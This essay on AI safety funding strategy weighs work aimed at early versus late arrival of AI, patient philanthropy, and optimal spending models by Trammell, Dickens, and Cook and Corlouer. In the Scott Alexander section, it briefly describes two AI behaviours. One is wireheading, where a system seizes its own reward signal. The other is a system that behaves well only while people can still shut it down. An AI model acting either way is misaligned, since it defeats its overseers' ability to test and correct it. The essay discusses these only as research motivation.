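The researchers' median of 18% lies between the two thresholds, which is why the models gave different answers in 2015. For anyone who thinks AI is at least as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the fifty years after, work aimed at the soonest dates comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3. Many forecasts are now close to those odds. Ord's median of 2038, for example, probably makes the earlier period almost as likely as the later one.

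These larger factors combine a 2026 probability with estimates of relevance, resources and past work that date from 2015 and would need redoing. The estimate of past work is the most doubtful. In 2015 the median researcher thought the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon one. The field has grown enormously since then, and many of its members study existing systems, which is clearly work on the soon problem. If the two problems have now received equal amounts of work, the second model's threshold rises from 1/3 to 1, and even odds of early arrival favor neither side.

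The estimate of total resources may be out of date too. In the first model, with the 2015 medians, the advantage of soon work disappears if the soon problem receives 3.3 times as much work as the researchers expected, which is a third as much as the later problem receives instead of a tenth. The field may have grown enough for that to be true. Early dates are neglected only while most people don't take them seriously, so a forecast that convinces everybody removes part of the reason to act on it. Forethought has more recently disputed that early arrival gives people more influence, partly because a later date gives them more time to increase their resources.

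Direct work is probably more relevant now than it was in 2015. A researcher then had to guess what kind of AI system might appear within 20 years, while a researcher in 2026 can experiment on systems that may closely resemble it. A new calculation would also need new dates, because the original "soon" period has only nine years left. Cotton-Barratt said that his cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and that other people could move it without changing the structure of the models.

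### Direct work for early dates, recruiting for late ones

Both models compare an hour of work on one problem with an hour on the other, but they can also be used to judge recruitment. Under the first model with the 2015 medians, an hour of recruiting for the later problem beats an hour of direct work on the soon problem if it produces more than about 3.3 hours of later work. The threshold may be lower, because people who work closer to the arrival date are less nearsighted. At even odds of early arrival, the threshold would be about 15 hours.

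Ord's guess of a hundred hours would easily meet either threshold, so Cotton-Barratt's first model does not refute Ord. It does count against spending today's hours on direct work for a distant date, because they are better spent on direct work on the soon problem or on recruiting people who can do the later work when the time comes. Cotton-Barratt similarly thought that work on the later problem was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people should design it with that in mind.

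On this view, the choice between capacity building and direct work is partly a choice of which AI arrival dates to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt expected that encouraging people into safety careers could take decades to produce results, which would make recruiting pointless for a 2035 deadline. But if newcomers can do useful work within a year, as some apparently do, recruiting also helps prepare for early dates.

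### The fear of looking silly

Cotton-Barratt did not want to rely entirely on models with such uncertain inputs, so he also asked whether people would naturally do too much or too little work on early dates. They might do too much, because people prefer to work on dangers that are close and concrete. But they also hate to look silly, which could lead them to do too little. If someone correctly assigns a 1% chance to AI arriving soon, then in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't, people looking back with better knowledge will think the chance was much lower than 1%, or even zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger effect, and took it as another reason to want more work on early dates.

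Such work could also damage the field. If it grew large and its supporters seemed confident that AI would arrive early, a decade without that arrival might make it harder to win attention for the later danger. Cotton-Barratt took this risk seriously but thought people could guard against it. Fear of looking silly is a weaker objection in 2026, because early arrival is now a common forecast and preparing only for the 2060s might feel more awkward.

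### An informal version of the argument

Scott Alexander's *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) also makes an informal case for starting early. Alexander was more than 95% confident of each of three claims: that humanity will eventually build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first, that AI will later go far beyond that level, and that human survival will then depend on the goals of AI systems. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and should therefore begin at once. His commenters mostly accepted the first three claims but doubted that anything done in 2015 would help.

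Skeptics of early safety research compared it with the fight against computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. Scott Alexander replied that early research could identify problems that affect many possible designs, even if it didn't produce a program that somebody could install in an AI system decades later. One of his examples was wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. He said he would be very surprised if future AI systems used neither reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) nor formal mathematical decision-making. Developers now train leading AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, so his guess that wireheading would be relevant was a good one.

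Slate Star Codex gave three reasons not to leave the work to better-informed successors:

- A system may behave well while people can still shut it down and badly once they cannot, so tests on weaker systems could mislead the people who run them.
- Human-level AI might improve itself to a far higher level within days or months, leaving no time for the research.
- Some problems take a very long time to solve. People had been thinking about Pascal's Wager, which raises the question of how to treat tiny chances of enormous rewards, for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the expert survey Ord used left only 25 years for a whole class of such problems.

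The first reason, that the danger does not always become clearer as it gets closer, directly answers the nearsightedness argument. The third is close to Ord's serial depth argument. It would support starting early even if everyone knew that AI was 25 years away, so it does not depend on Cotton-Barratt's claim that the soonest dates deserve extra attention.

Alexander did not think early research needed much money. People in the field had told him that, after a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, money was no longer the main constraint. He thought the field was short of able philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and AI researchers who would work on these problems and encourage their colleagues to take them seriously.

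## The case for investing money and giving later

If AI safety had more money than good people to hire, as Alexander's contacts told him in 2015, a funder could invest his money until that changed. Unspent money isn't lost the way a researcher's unused working hours are. It earns a return, and the funder may find better uses for it in the meantime.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made this case for charitable money in general in its October 2020 report *Investing to Give*. Its *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) summarizes the reasoning. Besides earning a return, the charity expected research to find better projects, and it wanted a reserve for sudden threats such as pandemics. It also thought governments and most donors neglected the far future. The summary opens with the claim that investing a gift before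 donating it could multiply it by 750,000, which is roughly what 7% a year produces over two centuries. At 5.2% a year, the multiple would be about 25,000.

The lower figure is the average yearly return on shares worldwide over the past 125 years, after inflation, according to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a 2025 forum post about gifts to the very poor. Income at the world's 10th percentile has grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years. If both rates continue, and doubling someone's income halves the value to them of an extra dollar, money invested for 30 years and then given does about 2.1 times as much good as money given now.

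This result is fragile because small changes in assumptions can erase it. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that a dollar loses value faster as people get richer, in inverse proportion to income raised to the power 1.59. That assumption shrinks the advantage of waiting from about 2.5% a year to about 1%. A commenter on the post suggests treating a 1% yearly chance of losing the money as a one-percentage-point cut in the annual return. Together, the two changes reduce the advantage to almost exactly zero.

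*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that poor people could invest the money themselves. If they received $10 billion today and invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. Most would presumably rather spend it sooner, so a donor who waits is overruling them. Trammell's reason for overruling them is that people are impatient partly because they may die or give in to temptation, and a donor need not share those motives.

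None of this carries over easily to AI. The *Simple Case* acknowledges that no simple model or finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) changes over time. A patient funder who cares about AI needs a more general argument than one about incomes.

### How much to spend each year

Economists have a standard rule for how much of his capital a funder should spend each year.

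Suppose a philanthropist is the only funder of some cause. He has a budget B, earns a return r on whatever he has not spent, and discounts later results at a rate δ. When he spends x dollars a year, the good done by one more dollar is proportional to x^(−c), where c measures how fast returns diminish. Doubling his spending halves the value of the next dollar if c = 1, and cuts it to about 35% of what it was if c = 1.5.

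On the best plan, he gains nothing by moving a dollar from one date to another. A dollar spent now is worth x₀^(−c). If he invests it for t years, it becomes e^(rt) dollars, each worth x_t^(−c), and he discounts the result by e^(−δt). The two must be equal:

x₀^(−c) = e^((r−δ)t) × x_t^(−c)

His spending therefore grows at a rate of (r−δ)/c per year. The plan must also use up exactly his budget. In today's money, the spending in year t costs x₀ × e^((r−δ)t/c) × e^(−rt), and adding this up over all future years gives x₀ / (r − (r−δ)/c). Setting that equal to B and rearranging gives the share of his capital that he should spend each year:

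spending rate = (δ + (c − 1) × r) / c

With c = 1.5, a 5% return and a 2% discount rate, he should spend (2 + 0.5 × 5)/1.5 = 3% of his capital a year. His capital then grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. If there is also a 12% annual hazard that money becomes useless, the discount rate rises to 14% and the spending rate to 11%, so his capital halves in less than 12 years.

| How fast returns diminish | Spending rate at a 2% discount rate | Spending rate at 14% |
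|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 2% | 14% |
| c = 1.5 | 3% | 11% |
| c = 3 | 4% | 8% |

As c rises, both rates approach 5%, at which he spends only his investment return and keeps his capital, because steeply diminishing returns make uneven spending wasteful however patient he is. At c = 1, which is Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption applied to yearly spending, he should spend at his discount rate, whatever his investment return. Below c = 1, the build-for-ever problem can come back. With c = 0.5 and a 2% discount rate, the formula gives minus 1%, so no plan is best because spending more slowly is always better.

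### When an arrival hazard belongs in the discount rate

The hazard belongs in the discount rate when arrival would make unspent money useless. 80,000 Hours describes two ways this could happen: humanity might destroy itself first, or everyone might become so rich that a gift no longer does much good. Either way, the hazard reduces the expected value of an invested dollar at a constant yearly rate, as discounting does, so the two rates add.

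A donor might still have plenty to do after transformative AI arrives. If he thinks his money would be just as useful after arrival in half of the possible cases, only half the hazard counts toward his discount rate. In the example, that makes the discount rate 8% and the spending rate 7%. Arrival could also make money more valuable, for instance if it could buy research from AI systems, and then some of the hazard would be a reason to save. Adding the hazard to the discount rate would count the same danger twice in a model that already accounts for arrival separately, as the small model does with h.

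A funder who only wants AI's arrival to go well should count the whole hazard, but the rule suits such a funder poorly. It assumes that each year's spending does its good in that year, whereas safety research accumulates and does its good when AI arrives. The models built for AI risk drop this assumption, and in several of them it is better to spend faster.

### Funders who differ in patience

The rule applies to a single funder, but AI safety has many, and they differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community that asked about pure time preference, which means caring less about benefits just because they come later. Of the 377 people who answered, 44% reported none and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

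Trammell modelled two funders of the same cause, each of whom cares only about the total that both spend. One discounts the future more than the other. If they fix their plans at the same moment, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything after it, however small the difference in their patience. If both planned to spend in 2030 and in 2040, each would have to be indifferent between spending a dollar in either year, or they would gain by moving money. But the patient funder cares relatively more about 2040, so if the impatient funder is indifferent, the patient funder will want to move money to 2040.

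She can do better still by committing first. Take c = 1.5 and a 5% return again, and give each funder $100 million. He discounts at 2% and would spend 3% a year if he were alone. She discounts at 8% and would spend 7%. Trammell's formulas then give:

| | She is the only funder | Both commit at once | She commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her yearly spending at the start | $7.0m | $10.0m | $12.0m |
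| When her money runs out and he takes over | never | after 17.2 years | after 12.6 years |
| Her yearly spending just before that | – | $7.1m | $9.3m |
| His yearly spending just after | – | $7.1m | $5.6m |

She spends faster because she knows he will pay for the later years. He would prefer that she spread out her spending, but once her money is gone, his best response is still to start spending. Total spending drops by about 40% on the day he takes over, which neither of them likes.

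Real funders can watch each other and change their plans, so Trammell also analysed a game in which they do. In one stable outcome, the two spending periods stay separate at every stage, with the same result as if she had committed first. This is the only stable outcome that matches how the funders would behave if the game had a distant but definite end. But there are many others, because the two can sustain any feasible plan they both prefer to this one if each knows that the other would respond to a breach by returning to separate periods. Patient funders can therefore do some of their spending early if they reach an understanding with the rest.

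The smaller the patient funder's share of the money, the longer he should wait. Suppose the impatient funder ignores him and spends 7% of her capital every year. With equal budgets, he waits about four years. If he has one dollar for every hundred of hers, he waits seventy years. Legal payout rules are therefore very costly to him. American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell proved that as a patient funder's share shrinks towards zero, the fraction of his budget he would give up to escape such a minimum approaches 100%. The impatient funder would never give up that large a fraction to escape an upper limit on spending. The proof assumes an endless future, in which the gains from waiting have no limit.

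Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, also let the patient funder subsidise later spending by less patient partners. He concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. In a forum discussion, he guessed that a perfectly patient funder who matched a typically impatient one would start spending after about fifty years. Someone who wanted to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years and would probably never reach the point of spending, but he thought waiting still had the best expected result.

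These results depend on a simple setting with two funders, fixed budgets, a single cause and a riskless return. Trammell relaxed the assumption that spending does its good at once by considering money that lowers the chance of human extinction in the year it is spent. If invested money buys a large enough reduction later, the patient funder again waits while the impatient one spends. He proved this only for funders who fix their plans at the start. The example also suits a danger that recurs every year, such as the risk of a pandemic. If the arrival of AI settles once whether humanity survives, money still invested at that point cannot reduce the risk.

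### Losing the money or its purpose

A fund that waits for decades may not survive. Trammell cites a 1961 newspaper report on the American government's fight against trusts that planned 500 years of compound interest. A 2021 bill would have imposed payout requirements on donor-advised funds, which let donors set money aside to give later and held almost $150 billion at the time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today* reports that Congress has more recently considered a sharp increase in the tax on foundations' investment income. It also describes a survey of 524 foundations, more than a quarter of which were considering limiting how long they would exist, partly because donors fear that later generations will not follow their wishes.

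Whether such risks call for faster spending depends on their form. A tax that takes 1% of the fund every year cuts its return from 5% to 4%. In the example, this lowers the best spending rate from 3% to 2.7%, because there is less money to spend over time. A 1% chance each year that a government seizes everything or the trustees abandon the founder's purpose works like a hazard. It raises the best rate from 3% to 3.7%, if we count only the years in which the founder's wishes are still followed.

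Either change is small for someone who plans to wait ten years, but the second kind of risk is severe over longer periods. If that risk is 1% a year, a fund has a 37% chance of lasting a century with its purpose intact and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

The EA Forum Wiki's *Patient altruism* entry lists William MacAskill's September 2019 forum essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* among the main writings on the subject. People often call such a time the "hinge of history". If we live in one, a donor who waits will miss the best chance there will ever be to affect the future.

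A funder's question is easier than MacAskill's, which is whether the present is the most influential time. With a 5% return and a 2% discount rate, a dollar spent now has to do about 4.5 times as much good as a dollar spent fifty years from now, or 20 times as much as one spent in a century. The present can meet that standard even if some other time is more influential. But it can also be important and still fall short, because a patient fund can wait for any of a great many future years.

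For AI, the case for waiting depends largely on whether people can still change the course of civilisation after transformative AI arrives. If AI fixes that course for good, the years before it will be far more influential than those after, and anybody who expects it within a decade has a strong reason to spend now. Otherwise, the fund may have better opportunities later. An influential time also favours spending the fund only if other donors are not already funding the work. Trammell doubted that COVID-19 was a good time to spend patient money, because most of the harm would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were willing to spend on it.

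### Hanson and Dai on waiting for warning signs

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a forum post drafted in August 2017, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's opinion that "foom" was still the main reason to worry about AI now. In this scenario, an AI system improves so quickly that a small group gains control of the world with little warning. In the discussion that followed, Hanson argued that without foom there would be warning signs, and that by then people would know much more and have far more resources. He thought that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time. In his view, a few people should keep watch, and the rest of the money should be saved for later.

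Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, replied that this made little sense for researchers, because declining to work today does not create a future researcher. He thought it made little sense for funders either, because plenty of other money would arrive once the danger was obvious, and a saved dollar would only add to a large pool that was hard to turn into qualified researchers. Hanson answered that there is nothing to debate unless somebody has something to reallocate. Dai agreed that the money could go elsewhere, for example to another cause that needed it now.

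In Trammell's game, the patient funder gains by waiting because the other funders will have spent their fixed budgets by the time he begins giving. Dai's objection rests on the opposite expectation, that other funders would arrive late with more money than anyone could use well.

Events since then support Dai's view. The AI safety workforce grew 40% a year between 2017 and 2025, or nearly fifteenfold, while money in shares grew 5.2% a year, or by half. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, a dollar saved in 2017 would have had to buy work about ten times as useful by 2025 to break even. Ord's 2014 guess about how much research improves with time is barely enough to meet that threshold. Dai's point about hiring may stop applying, however, because donors would no longer need to find researchers if AI systems could do the work.

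Other participants disputed Hanson's claim that time matters little. One guessed that a software team's output grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from ten programmers to a hundred would only double it. Another thought that separate teams might each have an independent chance of finding a breakthrough, in which case extra teams would help in proportion to their number. Dai thought that the safest ways of building AI might require solving hard philosophical problems that could take a century, so waiting for a clear ten-year warning would leave far too little time. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin once people could see what the systems looked like.

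### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Donors have put the patient strategy into practice on a small scale. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a fund that opened in November 2021 with $1 million. The fund invests in shares around the world and plans to make large grants only when an extraordinary need or opportunity appears. Trammell sits on its management committee.

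The fund now holds about $3.2 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It gives away less than 1% a year, to stay in practice at making grants, and its four grants from 2022 to 2025 total just under $12,000. The largest, $5,393, went to METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. That grant paid for evidence on how fast AI is advancing, which the fund's committee would need to know when to stop waiting.

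In November 2024, Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million within a couple of years. The fund is still far short of that, and at a 5.2% return with no new donations it would need about 22 more years. The target matters because the fund is due to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

Founders Pledge acknowledged that some donors were reconsidering patient philanthropy because of forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner. It advised anyone who thought AI more urgent to split their giving between its patient philanthropy fund and another fund that spends on catastrophic risks now. Giving What We Can no longer lists the patient philanthropy fund as a recommendation on its *Founders Pledge* page because it changed which evaluators it relies on, but donors can still give to the fund through Giving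 What We Can's website.

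## Models that recommend spending faster on AI risk

Two models built for AI risk, unlike the spending rule for patient funders, let safety research accumulate until AI arrives. Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, published the first in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer published a more detailed one in 2022. In both, funders should generally spend faster the sooner they expect AI. If the median date for AI's arrival is about a decade away, the best spending rate is 5% a year in Dickens's model and between 25% and 35% in Cook and Corlouer's.

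### A fund that keeps its value after AI arrives

Dickens modeled all AI safety donors as a single fund. Once a decade, its managers decide how much to spend on research, and they invest the rest. If total research spending has reached a certain threshold when AI arrives, the AI is friendly. Otherwise, everyone dies. The managers don't know when AI will arrive or what the threshold is. Dickens gave both the time until AI arrives and the threshold a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so either could turn out several times larger than its median.

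The managers want as much expected value as possible, where:

value = ln(capital left over) if humanity survives, and 0 if it does not

Leftover money has value because the survivors will have good things to spend it on. Each dollar spent on research therefore makes survival more likely but slightly less valuable.

In Dickens's model, the managers should spend nothing yet if AI is very unlikely to arrive this decade. The model assumes that they can turn any amount of money into research at once, so they lose nothing by waiting unless AI arrives in the meantime. If the median arrival date is within a few decades, they should spend about 3% of their capital a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AI has still not arrived. If it is a century away, they should wait fifty years and then spend about 1% a year. Spending falls after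 the median date partly because, under a log-normal distribution, the expected remaining wait grows the longer AI fails to appear.

In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value. The managers then spent a much larger share each decade, and in some cases everything at once. He worried that this made the question trivial, because a fund that can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it. In both versions, the managers should spend faster if AI is expected sooner.

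The weight on leftover money depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Surviving with $10 billion is worth 23 if Dickens counts in dollars, but 2.3 if he counts in billions. Spending half the fund then reduces the value of surviving by 3% if he counts in dollars and 30% if he counts in billions. His rates are therefore no more reliable than his view of how bad extinction is compared with ending up poorer.

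### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer also assumed a single funder, but one who cares only about whether AI goes well. The funder has three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is control over how others develop AI, which could come from personal contacts or from legislation. If the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence each year, in millions of dollars, the stocks change at these yearly rates:

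change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Unspent money grows at rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns, and the last terms represent depreciation. Influence makes further influence cheaper, so doubling the stock of influence raises the yield of new spending by 23%. But competition for AI developers' attention makes influence more expensive over time. The factor c, which represents this effect, was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022. The authors expected it to fall eventually to 0.02, when a dollar would buy a thirtieth of what it bought in 2022.

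Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The exponent 0.3 makes them partial substitutes. A funder with no influence is only 18% as prepared as one with the same research and an equal amount of influence. If AI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out near 1. S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The published formula omits the reciprocal, so it gives a "probability" that is greater than 1 and falls as preparedness rises. The write-up also sets the depreciation rate of influence at minus 25% and then subtracts it, which would make influence grow.

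The funder's objective adds up all the possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that AI arrives around time t. Each date contributes that chance times the chance of success if AI arrives then, reduced by the 2% discount for other catastrophes. Users supply two points of their forecast, such as the median and the date by which they are 75% confident AI will have arrived, and the program fits a log-normal distribution to them. The paper's three forecasts had medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the fitted curves imply roughly a 50%, 23% and 9% chance of arrival by 2030.

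### How the program finds a schedule

A schedule sets two spending rates for every moment until 2100, so nobody can simply try them all. Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time, narrows the search to schedules that meet certain conditions. It gives each stock a price at each moment, which is how much one more unit of it at that moment would add to U. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research must be worth exactly as much as a dollar saved:

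price of money = price of research × 0.3 × x_R^(−0.7)

If research becomes more valuable relative to money, the funder spends more until the two sides are equal again. The same condition applies to influence, with its own exponent.

The value of an extra unit of money, research or influence also changes over time. An extra dollar loses value at the rate of interest, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow. The value of extra research depends on the dates still ahead at which it might be needed. (The write-up's rule for how these values change is missing a minus sign.) By 2100 the money should have run out, and further research and influence should be worth nothing. The program is given the starting amounts and these end conditions. It begins with a guess at the whole path and adjusts it until the path meets every condition.

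A schedule can meet these conditions and still be worse than a very different one. The authors ran further searches to reduce this danger but could not rule it out.

### The recommended rates

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much this improves U compared with spending 4% a year for ever, half on research and half on influence.

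| Difficulty | Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 10% | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 4% | 35% (+12.3%) | 6–8% (+5.85%) | 5–9% (+1.55%) |

The hard cases have ranges because the write-up gives inconsistent rates, including 6.5% for the 2050 median. The text also describes the best schedule as "around 30%" better in the middle case, but the table gives 14.9%. The table is probably right, because 30% would not fit the pattern of the neighboring cases.

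These gains are relative. With the paper's standard inputs, the best schedule gives U a value of 0.317, or roughly a 32% chance of success. A 14.9% gain would mean raising that chance by about four percentage points, from about 28%. When safety is hard and AI arrives late, the schedule hardly matters. The paper treats all the gains as lower bounds, since better schedules may exist.

One estimate found that funders were spending at most 3% of their AI safety money a year. For example, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If it meant to devote a sixth of its $17.8 billion to AI risk, it spent less than 3% of that sixth. The estimate depends heavily on the figure of a sixth, which was a guess.

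A spending rate of 12% does not use up the fund when capital grows by 20% a year. Spending exactly what the fund earns comes within 5–15% of the best schedule in most cases.

The earlier rule for patient funders provides a rough check. In the research equation, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending to the power 0.7, so c = 0.7 in that rule. If every unit of research adds equally to the chance of success, arrival has a constant hazard and money earns 8.5%, the best spending rates are about 12%, 5% and 3% for medians of 8, 18 and 28 years. Like the medium-difficulty rates, they fall as the median gets later, but they are only about a third as high. Much of the difference probably comes from the S-shaped curve and from influence, whose rising price is another reason to spend early.

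Faster spending was better if research became cheaper as it accumulated, as the authors expected, but also if it became more expensive, which they could not explain. If research and influence were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly to build up influence, the scarcer of the two.

### Why difficulty matters in opposite ways

If the median date is 2030, a funder who thinks safety is hard should spend faster than one who thinks it is easy. If the median is 2040 or 2050, the funder who thinks it is hard should spend more slowly. The S-shaped curve probably explains this reversal.

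In the hard case, the chance of success starts at 4%. The first 20 units of preparedness raise it to 10%, the next 20 to 24%, and the next 20 to 46%, so each step adds more than the one before. In the easy case, the chance starts at 25%. Five units raise it to 48% and another five to 71%, after which the gains shrink.

A funder facing a hard problem therefore has to spend a lot at once to reach the steep part of the curve. With decades available, the cheapest approach is to let the money grow first, since early spending does little. With a median of 2030, waiting would probably mean missing the deadline, so the funder has to spend heavily right away. The best spending schedule is less extreme when the problem is easy, because moderate spending does a lot of good at any date.

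The size of the fund matters for the same reason. Richer funders should spend a larger share because they can reach the steep part sooner, while poorer ones should save until they can reach it. U falls from 0.317 to 0.092 with a tenth of the standard capital and rises to 0.668 with ten times the standard.

The curve under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption has no such steep middle, so once work has passed the minimum that the problem could require, a small fund has no reason to wait until it can afford a big push. A funder who accepts that assumption should give less weight to the advice that funders save when safety is hard.

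### Why Dickens's rates are lower

Cook and Corlouer assigned no value to money left over when AI arrives, so their funder has no reason to hold any back. They acknowledged that a funder might value leftover money. Dickens's abandoned draft shows how much this assumption can matter.

The models also differ on how quickly money turns into research. In Dickens's model, $1 billion buys the same research whether a funder spends it in one year or over ten. In Cook and Corlouer's, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research, before depreciation, as spending the whole $1 billion in one year, so a funder cannot make up for lost years. Their model also makes influence more expensive the longer a funder waits, which Dickens's leaves out.

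Different growth assumptions also explain some of the gap. In Cook and Corlouer's model, capital initially grows by 20% a year, while Dickens's managers invest in the market. When Cook and Corlouer tried lower growth rates, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the rate at which funders were then spending.

A foundation that also funds other causes is closer to the managers in Dickens's model, while Cook and Corlouer's objective better fits a donor who cares only about AI. In either case, the assumption that money turns instantly into research is hard to defend.

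### Uncertain inputs

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, and Cook guessed all their values quickly. In November 2022 he added a test that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible and allowed investments to lose money. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. He used few random draws and called the results preliminary.

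These rates are still higher than the 3% or less that funders were spending, but they are close to Dickens's highest rate and to the constant 4% that did worse in the main results. A recommendation of about 5% holds under a wide range of assumptions, while 35% requires both that advanced AI arrives early and that the problem is hard.

Trammell thought the paper's approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. He advised anyone using it to check the details very carefully. Another reader suspected that spending so much would backfire, for instance by giving funders a reputation for extravagance. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last, but there might be only a limited number worth funding.

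The model leaves out work that the funder does not pay for, such as safety research at universities. The authors considered this its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AI late. The omission doesn't matter if there is little such work, but if there is a lot, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AI, that AI systems do not make safety research cheaper, and that returns to spending diminish in the same way every year.

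### A fire alarm

The main results assume that funders get no warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a fire alarm, a short period before arrival when funders know the date and can quickly spend some of their remaining money. They guessed it would last six months, the lead a cautious AI laboratory might have over a less cautious rival. Spending 10% of their money in those six months raised U by 36% compared with no alarm. Spending 20% during a year-long alarm raised it by 56%.

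In this model, the prospect of an alarm made it better to spend more beforehand, whereas Hanson argued that a warning justifies saving. The authors guessed that this was because an alarm has much the same effect as a larger fund. It may also be because they assumed that last-minute work goes further when there is already plenty of research to build on. However, Cook's later test points the other way, as he expected that leaving the alarm out of it would raise the best spending rate.

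Trammell noticed another reason to doubt the gains from the alarm. The model's comparison of research during the alarm with research before it depends on the unit of money, which it should not. Last-minute research was meant to have very low returns, so it has an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. Suppose a funder spends $800 million a year. Measured in millions, this gives 800^0.05 = 1.4 units of research a year during the alarm and 800^0.3 = 7.4 before it. Measured in billions, it gives 0.99 during the alarm and 0.94 before it, so last-minute research comes out slightly more productive. Cook pointed out that the main results are unaffected, since they include no alarm, and that he had measured money in millions.

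### Capital and dates since 2022

The model's financial inputs went out of date in November 2022, the month after the paper appeared, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Cook and Corlouer had put the wealth of effective altruist donors at $32.3 billion and assumed that about $4 billion of it was for AI safety. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, accounted for $17 billion of the total. The assumed annual growth rate of 20% also depended on him, since it came from comparing the $32.3 billion with an estimated $10 billion in 2015. Without his fortune, growth would have been about 6% a year.

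In the model, halving the fund cuts U by 31%, and a smaller fund or slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate. Even with growth of only 5% a year, the authors found that funders should spend more than their investments earn. Their advice to spend more than 3% is therefore more robust than the 12% or 30% figures.

The dates have held up better. Someone who held the paper's earliest forecast in 2022, and has since learned only that AI has not yet arrived, would now have a median arrival date of about 2031. The 2030 column is probably the most relevant for people who expect AI soon, but its spending rates are for a $4 billion fund that was growing fast.

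Cook (2022) came closest to rerunning the model, two months after the first run, in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039, leaving the other inputs unchanged. He asked how much a funder who was wrongly certain of one forecast would gain by switching to the best schedule for the other. When safety was of medium difficulty, funders who had expected AI too late gained 35–40%, and those who had expected it too early gained 20%. When safety was hard, funders who had been wrongly confident that AI was near gained the most, because they were rushing to spend on a push they could have saved for.

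A funder whose confidence in the early forecast rose from 40% to 60% gained almost nothing by changing its spending schedule. Cook also found that funders were spending too slowly even for the later forecast, so in 2022 people who disagreed about the date could still agree to spend more.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar question for AI developers. It considers a developer that has a 12-month lead over its rivals and can use it for one pause. During the pause, the developer moves its research computing to safety, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. The knowledge from an early pause protects more of the later development, but more of it is obsolete by the time stronger systems appear. Safety research is also more productive in a later pause, because the AI models are better. This is Ord's trade-off between early and late work, except that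 the developer decides when the more dangerous systems arrive.

### How much a whole society should spend

Dickens, like Cook and Corlouer, asked how fast to spend a given fund. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asked how much of its income a society should spend on the problem. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also noted that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

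In his model, a single risk of extinction arrives after T years, and people choose a share of GDP to spend against it each year until then. If z is their total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^z

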